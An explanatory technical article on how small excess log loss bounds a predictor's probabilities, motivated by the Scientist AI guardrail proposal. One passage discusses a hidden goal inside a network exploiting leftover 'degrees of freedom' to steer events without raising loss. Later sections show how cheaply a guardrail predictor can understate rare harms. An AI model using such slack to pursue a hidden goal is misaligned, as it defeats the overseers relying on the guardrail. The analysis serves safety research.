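# How much behavioral freedom a small residual training loss permits

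## Training loss, its floor and the gap between them

Residual training loss is the amount by which a trained predictor's loss exceeds the lowest loss any predictor could reach on the same task. Developers train language models, and many other forecasting systems, by adjusting them step by step to lower a loss. They run out of time, data or computing power before the loss reaches its minimum, so the finished system differs somewhere from the ideal one. AI safety researchers want to know how far it can differ on a particular answer, especially on a rare question where a wrong answer could do severe harm. Some of their proposals treat the safe system as the one that exactly minimizes a training objective, but nobody expects to build that system.

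### Predictors and log loss

A predictor Q is a function that takes a query x and returns a probability Q(y | x) for each possible answer y. A language model is a predictor whose query is the text so far and whose possible answers are the next tokens (words or fragments of words). Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, work with true-or-false statements instead. Their Predictor assigns each query a number strictly between 0 and 1 and keeps no memory from one query to the next.

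The target, P, is the distribution that minimizes the training loss. When developers train on recorded examples, P is the distribution the examples come from. In other designs, P is a Bayesian posterior, the distribution that results from combining a prior (a starting distribution over possible explanations) with data. P can be wrong about the world. As Bengio and colleagues note, a posterior can be mistaken when the data are insufficient or the prior is bad, and a predictor that matched it exactly would repeat its mistakes. Excess loss doesn't capture these mistakes because it measures only the distance from the predictor to P.

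The log loss for a single answer is −ln Q(y | x), the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual answer y. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.61 if it was 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

The expected loss is the average log loss over queries drawn from the training distribution and their answers drawn from P. Machine-learning researchers usually call this average the cross-entropy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats it as the standard objective for base models, meaning language models before training with rewards. Later reinforcement learning can move a model away from the minimum of log loss, so arguments from a small excess loss apply most directly to the base model.

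### Why the loss has a floor

Take a single query and leave x out of the notation. For any answer y,

−ln Q(y) = −ln P(y) + ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

since the two ln P(y) terms cancel. Now average both sides over answers drawn from P:

expected loss of Q = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) = Σ P(y) · (−ln P(y))

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

H(P) is the entropy of the target, which is the loss when Q equals P. Training cannot change it because it does not depend on Q. KL(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected log ratio of P's probability to Q's when the answers come from P.

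The divergence is never negative, a result known as Gibbs' inequality. For every positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Substituting t = Q(y)/P(y) and averaging over P turns the left side into −KL(P‖Q). The right side becomes the total probability under Q of the answers that have nonzero probability under P, minus 1, which is at most zero. So KL(P‖Q) is at least zero, and it equals zero only when Q and P agree on every answer.

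Entropy is therefore a floor, the irreducible loss, and whatever a predictor incurs above it is exactly a KL divergence. With many queries the same identity holds for each one, and averaging gives

excess loss of Q = average over queries x of KL(P(· | x) ‖ Q(· | x))

A biased coin shows the quantities at work. Suppose that it lands heads with probability 0.7 and that the predictor gives heads 0.6.

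| Loss in nats | Heads | Tails | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (gives heads 0.7) | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| Predictor (gives heads 0.6) | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.632 |
| Difference | 0.154 | −0.288 | 0.022 |

The entropy is 0.6109 nats and the predictor's expected loss is 0.6325, so the gap is 0.0216. The target has a lower loss on average, but the predictor has a lower loss on tails because it gives tails a probability of 0.4, compared with the target's 0.3. Reversing the order of the divergence gives a slightly different value, KL(Q‖P) = 0.0226.

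The floor applies to the expected loss, so a predictor can go below it on a finite sample. If ten flips of this coin give eight heads, a predictor that assigns heads a probability of 0.8 averages 0.500 nats on those flips, while one that assigns the true probability of 0.7 averages 0.526. A predictor that has fitted chance patterns in its training data can therefore have a low training loss and still have a sizeable excess loss on fresh draws.

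### One minimum, on the queries that training covers

Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting the true distribution. The idea came from meteorology, where Glenn Brier in 1950 wanted a rule under which forecasters could not gain by reporting probabilities they didn't believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Good (1952) with the result that log loss is strictly proper.

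When a predictor answers many queries, the loss determines its answers only on the queries that training draws. Waghmare and Ziegel state a theorem that, under a strictly proper rule, a predictor minimizes the average score over randomly drawn queries if and only if it matches the true conditional distribution, except on a set of queries with total probability zero. Suppose that the training distribution contains questions about a red coin and none about a blue one. Answers about the blue coin then don't affect the loss, so a predictor can be exactly at the floor whatever it answers about blue. Those answers depend on how the network generalizes.

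Other strictly proper rules have the same optimal predictor as log loss but rank imperfect predictors differently, so whether a predictor is nearly optimal depends on the rule, and more data does not remove the disagreement. Brier's rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails). It rates forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 for the coin as equally good, each with an excess of 0.01. The excess under log loss is 0.022 for 0.6 and 0.028 for 0.8.

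Log loss is used partly because it depends only on the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened. When there are more than two possible answers, it is essentially the only proper scoring rule with this property, as *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) recounts. This suits training text, which shows which word came next but not which others could have.

### The set of near-optimal predictors

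For a small number ε, the near-optimal predictors are those whose excess loss is at most ε. When ε is zero, the set contains only the target and any predictors that differ from it only on uncovered queries. When ε is positive, the set contains infinitely many predictors. For the single coin, the set at ε = 0.022 includes every predicted probability of heads from about 0.60 to 0.79.

*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses a definition of this kind for text. Under this definition, a language model is accurate if its KL divergence over a sequence of T tokens is below T times ε, so the allowance grows with the length of the text. Over long generations, a model that meets it can still be much more or less uncertain about its own text than about real text.

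Bengio and colleagues divide predictors more finely, into loss bands of predictors with nearly the same value of the training objective. Their 2026 safety theorem concerns the share of dangerous predictors in each band.

Training is unlikely ever to produce some members of the near-optimal set, because it does not pick from the set at random. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a simple argument about overconfidence. Suppose we multiply all of a model's probabilities above a certain threshold by a factor s and renormalize. If moving s slightly away from 1 lowers the loss, the model is not at a local minimum, and a network flexible enough to make that adjustment would keep improving until it no longer helped. Crude, uniform overconfidence should therefore mostly disappear in training. The argument does not cover errors that no easy adjustment of the network would remove, and those can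 persist within the gap.

### Where the question comes from

The safety question goes back to February 2025, when *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents that plan and act on their own. The system would have a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, a neural network that answers questions with probabilities. One proposed use is as a guardrail that estimates how likely an action an agent plans to take is to cause harm, and blocks the action when the estimate passes a threshold.

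Part of the safety case rests on the training objective's global optimum, where the training loss is exactly zero and the network gives the desired conditional probability for each query. Apart from avoidable special cases, this solution is unique, so more computing power brings the network closer to a known solution. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with ordinary language models, in which they see deceptive behavior becoming more common as computing power grows.

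Uniqueness matters to them because a hidden goal could exploit its absence. If several answers to a query were equally correct under the objective, a goal-directed process inside the network could choose the one that steered events toward its goal without raising the loss. They call this leeway "degrees of freedom". Their example is a question that assumes something impossible. The conditional probability is then zero divided by zero, so every answer satisfies the objective. Their remedy is to keep the questions consistent.

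An excess loss above zero brings back some of the leeway. In the coin example, every forecast between 0.60 and 0.79 has an excess loss of at most about 0.022. Moving away from 0.7 raises the loss, unlike the choice of answer to the impossible question, but that increase is already included in the excess loss of a system that stopped training at 0.022. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finite computing power leaves "room for unexpected behavior", which they propose to control with confidence intervals and guardrails.

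They describe two ways for training to fall short. The network can get the details of a good theory slightly wrong, in which case they would estimate the size of the error and use a more conservative threshold. It can also miss a good theory altogether. To reduce that risk, they suggest supplying every theory human scientists have proposed, though they accept that this cannot guarantee that the network will find better ones. A confidence interval helps less here, because a method that estimates error from the theories the network has found may not account for one it has missed.

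The proposal's objective belongs to a family of methods that includes generative flow networks, and it differs from plain log loss on data. Generative flow networks train a network to match a distribution known only up to a scaling constant, such as prior times likelihood. The objective in the 2026 work is more abstract. Bengio and colleagues require only that it is never negative and equals zero only at the posterior. A value of 0.02 on such an objective need not mean an average KL divergence of 0.02 nats, so anyone who wants to apply results about log loss has to establish the conversion first. For both log loss and this objective, a proof about the minimum does not by itself cover the predictors near it.

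How much freedom the gap leaves depends on its size, which queries it comes from, and how people or programs use the answers.

The size of the gap is hard to measure. A developer training a model on text sees only the total loss, which is the sum of the entropy (the floor) and the divergence (the gap), so separating the two requires an estimate of the floor.

The same average excess loss can also come from very different patterns of error. An average excess of 0.022 nats could mean 0.022 nats on every query, or 2.2 nats on one query in a hundred and none on the rest. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026), a study of learned approximations to an ideal Bayesian predictor, notes that residual error "need not be spread evenly". The uneven pattern is the worrying one if the query with the large error is about a dangerous action.

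The effect of a prediction error also depends on how the prediction is used. Someone offered an even-odds bet on heads will take it whether the forecast probability of heads is 0.6 or 0.7. A guardrail that blocks actions at a predicted risk of 0.65 will allow an action at 0.6 and block it at 0.7. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* notes that a small change in predicted returns can reverse a decision near a tie. For agents defined through ideal Bayesian values, replacing the ideal predictor with an approximation can also change when the agent yields control.

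## From a small divergence to a changed probability

Excess loss is an average of KL divergences, but people usually act on a single probability, such as the chance that a planned action will cause severe harm. Some standard results in statistics and information theory connect the two. Suppose that KL(P‖Q) is at most ε nats on one query, and that the target P gives severe harm probability p while the predictor Q gives it probability q. We want to know how far q can be from p.

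In this section, ε is the divergence for the complete answer to that one query, not a developer's average over many queries or over the tokens of a long text.

### Total variation distance and Pinsker's inequality

The total variation distance between P and Q, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1. If we can list the possible answers, it equals half the sum of the differences |P(y) − Q(y)|. Suppose that a query has three possible answers:

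| | No harm | Minor harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target P | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Predictor Q | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The differences are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, so the total variation distance is 0.02. The probability of "some harm" changes by that much, from 0.10 under P to 0.12 under Q, and no event's probability changes by more. KL(P‖Q) is 0.0038 nats.

Pinsker's inequality limits the distance in terms of the divergence:

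TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2)

In the example the right side is 0.044, about twice the actual distance. Pinsker first published the inequality, with a weaker constant, in a 1960 Russian book. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, credits Kullback, Csiszár and Kemperman with independently finding the best constant.

The proof starts with events that either happen or don't. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p under P, and q and 1 − q under Q, the divergence is

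d(p‖q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence d(p‖q) is zero at q = p, and its slope in q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the slope has magnitude at least 4|q − p|. Integrating the slope from p to q gives d(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)², which is Pinsker's inequality for two outcomes.

When P and Q are distributions over many answers, the event on which their probabilities differ most can be treated as a two-outcome question. If P and Q give that event probabilities p and q, then |p − q| is the total variation distance (TV). The two-outcome divergence is at most KL(P‖Q), for a reason given below, so 2·TV² is also at most KL(P‖Q).

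Pinsker's inequality is tightest for events with probability near one half. If a coin is fair and the predictor gives heads 0.57, the divergence is 0.0099 nats. The inequality then bounds the total variation distance at 0.0703, and the true distance is 0.07. Canonne uses a fair coin and a slightly biased one to show that no smaller constant would work, since the ratio of KL to TV² approaches 2 as the bias shrinks.

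### Large divergences

Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2), which reaches 1, the largest possible distance, when the divergence is 2 nats. Above 2 nats the bound gives no information, and Canonne calls it "totally and utterly useless" in that range. A single query can have a divergence that large even when the average is small. In the previous section's example, one query in a hundred has a divergence of 2.2 nats.

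Pinsker's inequality also cannot show that P and Q overlap at all when the divergence is above 2 nats, although any finite divergence means that they do. If they put all their probability on different answers, the divergence would be infinite.

An inequality that Bretagnolle and Huber published in 1978 can:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(P‖Q)))

The right side is below 1 for every finite divergence. Canonne gives a short proof. Summed over all answers y, the smaller of P(y) and Q(y) adds up to 1 − TV, and the larger adds up to 1 + TV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these two totals, 1 − TV², is at least the square of the sum of √(P(y)·Q(y)). By Jensen's inequality (the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average), that square is at least e^(−KL). Rearranging 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL) gives the bound.

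The tightest possible bound of this kind is the largest total variation distance that two distributions can have at a given divergence. Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, worked out this maximum and showed that two outcomes are enough to reach it, which reduces the problem to minimizing a function of one variable. The result has no simple formula, but it is easy to compute. Koolen's expression gives the last column of the table.

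| KL(P‖Q) in nats | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Largest possible TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.627 | 0.486 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 | 0.664 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.930 | 0.865 |
| 3 | no limit | 0.975 | 0.950 |

Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter bound than the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality for small divergences, and it is almost exact near zero. The two bounds cross at about 1.6 nats, and *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses that threshold to choose between them. Canonne proves that the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is never more than √2 times Pinsker's, so someone who wants a single formula for all cases loses little by using it. *On f-Divergences* (2018) recommends it because it gives a simple closed-form limit on the distance.

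For divergences of 2 nats or more, the largest possible distance is very close to 1 − e^(−KL). A predictor reaches this distance when the target gives an answer probability 1 and the predictor gives it only e^(−KL). At 2.2 nats, for example, a predictor could give only an 11% chance to an answer that has probability 1 under the target.

### Grouping outcomes and the exact range

Both inequalities hold for every pair of distributions and every event, so they must allow for the worst case. If we're interested in one event and have some idea how likely it is, as we usually do, we can get a tighter bound by applying the two-outcome divergence to it directly.

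This works because grouping outcomes together can't raise the divergence. If we record only whether severe harm occurred, we lose the distinction between minor harm and none, which might have helped to tell P from Q. The two should therefore look at least as alike as before. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) state in *Fano's inequality for random variables* for any transformation of the data and a wide family of divergences.

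In the two-outcome case we can see exactly what grouping discards. For an event with probability p under P and q under Q,

KL(P‖Q) = d(p‖q) + p · KL(inside the event) + (1 − p) · KL(outside the event)

The last two divergences compare how P and Q divide probability among the answers within each group. By Gibbs' inequality, neither can be negative, so d(p‖q) is at most KL(P‖Q). In the three-answer example, the event "severe harm" gives d(0.01‖0.02) = 0.0031 nats. The other 0.0007 nats comes from the difference in how P and Q divide the remaining probability between minor harm and no harm.

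So if KL(P‖Q) is at most ε, then d(p‖q) is at most ε too. For a fixed p, d(p‖q) is zero at q = p and rises as q moves away in either direction. The permitted values of q therefore form an interval around p, and its ends are the points where d(p‖q) equals ε. There's no formula for the ends, but Seldin notes in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) that a binary search finds them, since d is convex in q. The range of forecasts for the biased coin in the previous section, from about 0.60 to 0.79, comes from solving d(p‖q) = ε.

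For every value q in the interval, some predictor gives the event probability q. Multiplying the target's probability for each answer inside the event by q/p, and for each answer outside it by (1 − q)/(1 − p), produces such a predictor. This leaves the proportions within each group unchanged, so the predictor's divergence from the target is exactly d(p‖q). Narrowing the interval therefore requires further information about the predictor.

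The same range applies to average ratings. Suppose a guardrail rates the harm from each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the expected ratings under P and Q can replace the event probabilities p and q. They prove this by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and defining an event that occurs when the number falls below the rating. The probability of that event equals the expected rating.

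### A hazard of one percent

Suppose that the true probability of severe harm is 1%, by which we mean the target's probability, and that the divergence on this query is at most 0.01 nats. We need the values of q for which

0.01 · ln(0.01/q) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/(1 − q)) ≤ 0.01

Trying a few values on each side of 1% gives:

| Reported hazard q | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3.1% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
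| d(1%‖q) in nats | 0.0141 | 0.0100 | 0.0019 | 0 | 0.0031 | 0.0099 | 0.0166 |

At q = 0.16%, the first term is 0.0183 and the second is −0.0084, so they sum to almost exactly 0.01. A finer search gives a range of 0.159% to 3.11%. The predictor can give about a sixth of the true hazard, or about three times as much, and stay within 0.01 nats of the target on this query.

Pinsker's inequality allows a difference of up to √0.005, or 7.1 percentage points, which around 1% means any probability from zero to 8.1%. It can't exclude a predictor that reports no hazard, although such a predictor would have an infinite divergence from the target. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound is looser at this divergence and allows up to 11%.

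Seldin gives a refinement of Pinsker's inequality that depends on p. If d(p‖q) is at most ε, then q is at most p + √(2pε) + 2ε and at least p − √(2pε). The upper limit here is 4.4%, which is much closer to the exact 3.1%. The lower limit is −0.4%, which is no help, and it is positive only when p is more than 2ε.

A different lower limit is never zero. The last part of d(p‖q), −(1 − p) · ln(1 − q), can't be negative, and (1 − p) · ln(1 − p) is at least −p. It follows that

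q ≥ p · e^(−(1 + ε/p))

For the 1% hazard this gives 0.135%, close to the exact 0.159%.

The order of the two distributions matters. Excess log loss is KL(P‖Q), with the target first. If a training method instead limited the reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), to 0.01 nats, the reported hazard could lie anywhere from about 0.0006% to 2.7%. The upper end is slightly better than under the same limit on KL(P‖Q), but the lower end is far worse, so limiting the reverse divergence gives much less protection against a predictor that understates a danger.

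### Why absolute bounds are weak for rare events

For a given divergence, Pinsker's inequality puts the same limit on the difference between p and q however large p is. A difference of 7 percentage points hardly matters for an event with a 50% chance, but it is seven times the probability of an event with a 1% chance.

Pinsker's inequality loses accuracy because its proof replaces 1/(q(1 − q)) with its minimum value, 4, which occurs at q = 0.5. *KL Before and After Mixing* (2026) has a one-line version of the proof in which the same quantity, 1/(u(1 − u)), is the curvature of the two-outcome divergence. At u = 0.01 the curvature is 101, so near a probability of 1% the inequality underestimates the divergence by a factor of about 25 and overstates the permitted change in probability by a factor of about 5.

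The following ranges all assume a divergence of at most 0.01 nats.

| True probability p | Exact range for q | Range from Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43.0% to 57.0% | 42.9% to 57.1% |
| 10% | 6.3% to 14.8% | 2.9% to 17.1% |
| 1% | 0.16% to 3.1% | 0 to 8.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.0000017% to 1.35% | 0 to 7.2% |
| 0.01% | practically 0 to 1.05% | 0 to 7.1% |

As the event becomes rarer, the exact range gets narrower in percentage points but much wider as a proportion of p. A predictor can assign a probability of 6.3% to a 10% risk, but about one in 60 million to a 0.1% risk.

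For small p the proportional range depends almost entirely on the ratio ε/p. Write r for q/p, the factor by which the predictor misstates the probability. When p and q are both small, d(p‖q) is approximately p · (r − 1 − ln r), so r must satisfy

r − 1 − ln r ≤ ε/p

In the worked example ε/p is 1, and r can run from 0.16 to about 3.1. When p is 0.1%, ε/p is 10 and the smallest permitted r is around 1/60,000. *On the Relationship Between Information-Theoretic Privacy Metrics And Probabilistic Information Privacy* (2023) proves, without the approximation, that for a fixed ratio between the two probabilities, the two-outcome divergence never falls as p rises. A given divergence therefore permits more proportional error when the event is rarer. For the same reason, understating the probability of a rare danger adds little to log loss.

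This gives a rough rule for how small ε has to be. To guarantee that a predictor reports at least half of a small hazard's true probability p, the divergence on that query must be below about 0.19p nats. That is about 0.0019 nats for a 1% hazard and about 0.0000002 nats for a one-in-a-million hazard.

The limit is different when a predictor overstates a risk. If the target gives an event zero probability, d(0‖q) is −ln(1 − q), so q can be at most 1 − e^(−ε), which is just under 1% when ε = 0.01. A predictor with a small divergence therefore can't assign a large probability to a negligible risk, but it can rate a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. Whether that overestimate is harmless depends on how the prediction is used.

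### Why a small total variation distance doesn't imply a small divergence

By Pinsker's inequality, a small KL divergence implies a small total variation distance. The converse is false, because two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation and still have an arbitrarily high divergence, as Sason and Verdú (2015) point out in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence*.

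For example, suppose the predictor gives the 1% hazard a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and otherwise keeps the target's proportions. The total variation distance is 0.01, because no event's probability changes by more than that. The divergence is about 2.25 nats, because the hazard occurs one time in a hundred and the predictor's log loss is then very large. If the predictor gave the hazard a probability of zero, the divergence would be infinite and the distance would still be 0.01.

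The divergence can be bounded in this direction if the predictor gives every answer a probability of at least some positive number η. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives an upper bound of (2/η) · TV². Sason and Verdú improve this to ln(1 + 2·TV²/η), which grows much more slowly as η shrinks.

Neither version helps much with a language model. A model that chooses among 50,000 tokens must give at least one of them a probability of 1/50,000 or less, so η is at most 1/50,000. Even at that value, a total variation distance of 0.01 allows a divergence of up to 10 nats under the first formula and 2.4 under the second. Real models give most tokens far lower probabilities, which loosens both limits further. Finding that a model's probabilities are all within one percentage point of the target's would therefore not establish that its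 excess loss is small.

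## Which errors log loss punishes and which it barely notices

In the previous section, we worked out which probabilities a given divergence permits. We can also start from a particular error and calculate how much it adds to the expected log loss on that query. Some serious errors add very little.

### The cost of misstating a rare event

If the target gives an event probability p, the predictor gives it q, and the two agree on everything else, the extra expected loss is d(p‖q). When the predictor overstates a rare event's probability by a factor r, this is approximately p · (r − 1 − ln r), as in the previous section. The r − 1 comes from cases where the event doesn't happen, and the −ln r from cases where it does. When the predictor understates the probability by a factor r, so that q = p/r, the extra loss is approximately p · (ln r − 1 + 1/r).

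| Factor r | Cost of understating | Cost of overstating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19p | 0.31p |
| 10 | 1.40p | 6.70p |
| 100 | 3.62p | 94.4p |
| 1,000 | 5.91p | 992p |

A predictor that reports 0.01% for a true hazard of 1% has an expected excess log loss of 0.01 × 3.62, or about 0.036 nats. One that reports 1% for a true hazard of 0.01% has an excess of about 0.0095 nats. Understating the 1% hazard adds almost four times as much loss as overstating the 0.01% hazard, but only because the 1% hazard is a hundred times as likely. For a given small hazard, overstating it by a factor of 100 adds about 26 times as much loss as understating it by the same factor.

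The comparison reverses if we measure errors in percentage points. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that, of two forecasts equally far from the true probability, the log score favors the one that gives the less likely outcome too much probability. For a 1% hazard, a forecast of 0.5% adds 0.0019 nats to the expected loss, while a forecast of 1.5% adds 0.0010.

A predictor that assigns zero probability to a possible event has infinite expected log loss. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. But if an event's true probability is p, each further tenfold understatement adds only about 2.3p nats to the expected loss. Understating a one-in-a-million hazard a hundredfold adds 0.0000036 nats. To add 0.01 nats, the predictor would have to report a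 probability with more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point.

Other scoring rules penalize errors in rare-event probabilities even less. For small errors, according to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), the expected penalty is half the squared error multiplied by a factor that depends on the rule. The factor is 2 for the Brier score and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log score. At a probability of one in a million, log loss is about 500,000 times as sensitive as the Brier score, but its expected penalty for understating that probability a hundredfold is still negligible.

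On a finite set of examples, understating a rare hazard can look like an improvement. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) treats the difference between two forecasts' scores as a random variable with two possible values, depending on whether the event occurs. Suppose one predictor gives a one-in-a-million hazard its true probability and another gives it one in a hundred million. Each time nothing happens, the second predictor's loss is lower by about a millionth of a nat. If the hazard occurs, the second predictor's loss is higher by 4.6 nats. Over 100,000 such queries, there is a 90% chance that the hazard never occurs and the second predictor has the lower total loss.

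### Answers the target rules out

As the previous section showed, a predictor with an excess loss of ε nats can give a total probability of up to 1 − e^(−ε) to answers the target rules out, and it can put all of that on a single answer. The limit is 9.5% at 0.1 nats and 50% at 0.69 nats. Ruled-out answers never occur, so they raise the loss only by leaving less probability for the possible ones. Giving the same probability to a nonsense word or to a dangerous instruction therefore raises the loss by the same amount.

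### The same limit on the reversed divergence

This ceiling hardly depends on how unlikely an answer is under the target. If we limit KL(Q‖P) instead, the ceiling falls as the answer becomes less likely, because KL(Q‖P) weights each answer by the predictor's own probability of giving it. The table shows, for each divergence, the highest probability that a predictor can give to an answer when that divergence is at most 0.01 nats.

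| Target's probability | Limit on KL(P‖Q) | Limit on KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 1.05% | 0.38% |
| One in a million | 1.00% | 0.16% |
| One in a billion | 1.00% | 0.079% |
| 0 | 1.00% | 0 |

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves the general pattern for a system that chooses actions. The paper studies training a system to imitate its own successful attempts, and compares ways of limiting how far the new behavior can move from the old. If KL(new‖old) is at most ε, an action that had a very small probability δ under the old system can rise to a probability of at most about ε/ln(1/δ). This approximation becomes accurate slowly as δ shrinks, and at one in a million it gives 0.07%, about half the exact figure in the table. Making the action another thousand times rarer only halves the ceiling.

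Russo also considers the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability. Under it, the ceiling falls with the square root of δ, and a limit of 0.01 would cap the one-in-a-million action's probability at about 0.01%.

Limiting KL(Q‖P) gives less protection against understated dangers, as the 1% hazard in the previous section showed, because dropping an event of probability p adds only about p nats to the divergence. Trust Region Policy Optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, limits KL(old‖new), the same order as log loss. Russo explains that this constraint penalizes the new system for abandoning actions the old one took. Russo calls KL(new‖old) the "forward" divergence, while many writers on generative models use that name for the other order, so it is safer to check which distribution comes first.

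### Errors that limited data force

All the errors so far increase a predictor's loss relative to its target. A shortage of data causes a different kind of error, which remains however long a developer trains on the same examples. Suppose the training text gives no information about a person's birthday. The best a predictor can do is give all 365 dates the same probability, so if it names a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365.

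Whether this counts as excess loss depends on the target. The data distribution gives the true date probability 1, so the predictor's divergence from it is ln 365, or 5.9 nats. A Bayesian posterior gives the dates the same probabilities as the predictor does, so the divergence from it is zero.

Even with missing data, however, the predictor can't strongly favor one date without substantially increasing its loss. Giving one date a probability of 50% adds 0.67 nats of loss relative to predicting the posterior. An excess loss of 0.01 nats would let the predictor raise one date's probability from 0.27% to about 1.8%.

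Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, calculated how often a language model must invent facts for this reason. They assume that every training document states at most one fact, that all these facts are true, and that false statements of the same kind vastly outnumber true ones. They also assume that the training data give no hint about which unseen statements are true. Their model is calibrated, meaning that among the statements to which it gives probability z, the average probability of a statement in real text is also z.

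Their argument uses an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing. To estimate the chance that the next document will contain a fact not seen before, count the facts that have appeared exactly once and divide by the number of documents. A calibrated model has to give the unseen statements, taken together, roughly this much probability. Since it can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all are false, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of n training documents,

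rate of invented facts ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

If half of all social media posts about what people ate for lunch contain a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. The result doesn't apply to facts that appear many times, such as references to published articles, or to facts that follow from rules, such as which of two numbers is larger. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get those facts wrong, so such errors must have other causes, such as a network that is too small.

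A model that only repeated its training documents would never invent anything, but it would give every unseen fact a probability of zero, so its expected log loss would be infinite. Log loss therefore pushes a model to spread some probability over statements it has never seen, most of them false. In simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen only once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved this rate in some cases, but it also raised the KL divergence, which means the model predicted less accurately.

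In 2025, Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* turns a language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. When the classifier is tested on an equal mixture of true statements and random errors, the model's rate of generating errors is at least twice the classifier's error rate, minus a term for miscalibration and a term that is small when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones.

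For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, this gives a lower limit on the error rate that is close to the share of questions answered exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full formula also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a calibrated model, that lowers the limit from 20% to about 8% with a million examples and 19% with a billion.

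The weakest assumption is that all unseen statements are equally plausible. *Innovation* (2026) notes that, if Kalai and Vempala's conditions are relaxed in one respect, the error term grows with the size of the corpus until the bound is uninformative. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace the assumption for a limited set of candidates that the data make plausible but neither confirm nor rule out. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, a model should produce one discovery for every falsehood it draws from that set. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes, and the models trained on data with more facts seen once made more correct proposals. Some of the probability a model gives to unseen statements can therefore lead to discoveries, though the training data alone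 can't show which proposals are correct.

### Where a language model's loss sits

Developers normally see a single loss figure averaged over all tokens, and common tokens dominate it. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well language models fit different kinds of text, found that 5% of the entries in a model's vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the total loss. The model predicted common entries better than rare ones on average, but the common entries occurred so often that they added more to the total loss.

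A design choice can therefore lower the average loss while worsening predictions of rare words. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that enlarging the vocabulary of an 85-million-parameter network trained on 30 billion tokens reduced the loss on the 2,500 most frequent words and increased it on the rarest 20,000, while the overall loss fell. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) proves that strengthening weight decay, a common penalty on large network weights, raises the loss on rare tokens faster than on common ones, even when training reaches the exact minimum of the penalized objective.

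Loss also varies from token to token within a text. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, trained models on worked solutions that two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, wrote for about 500,000 mathematics problems. On the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, this training raised the share of tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats from about 55% to about 75%. The tokens with the highest loss were mostly words that begin a new step of reasoning, such as "Perhaps", "Thus" and "Check".

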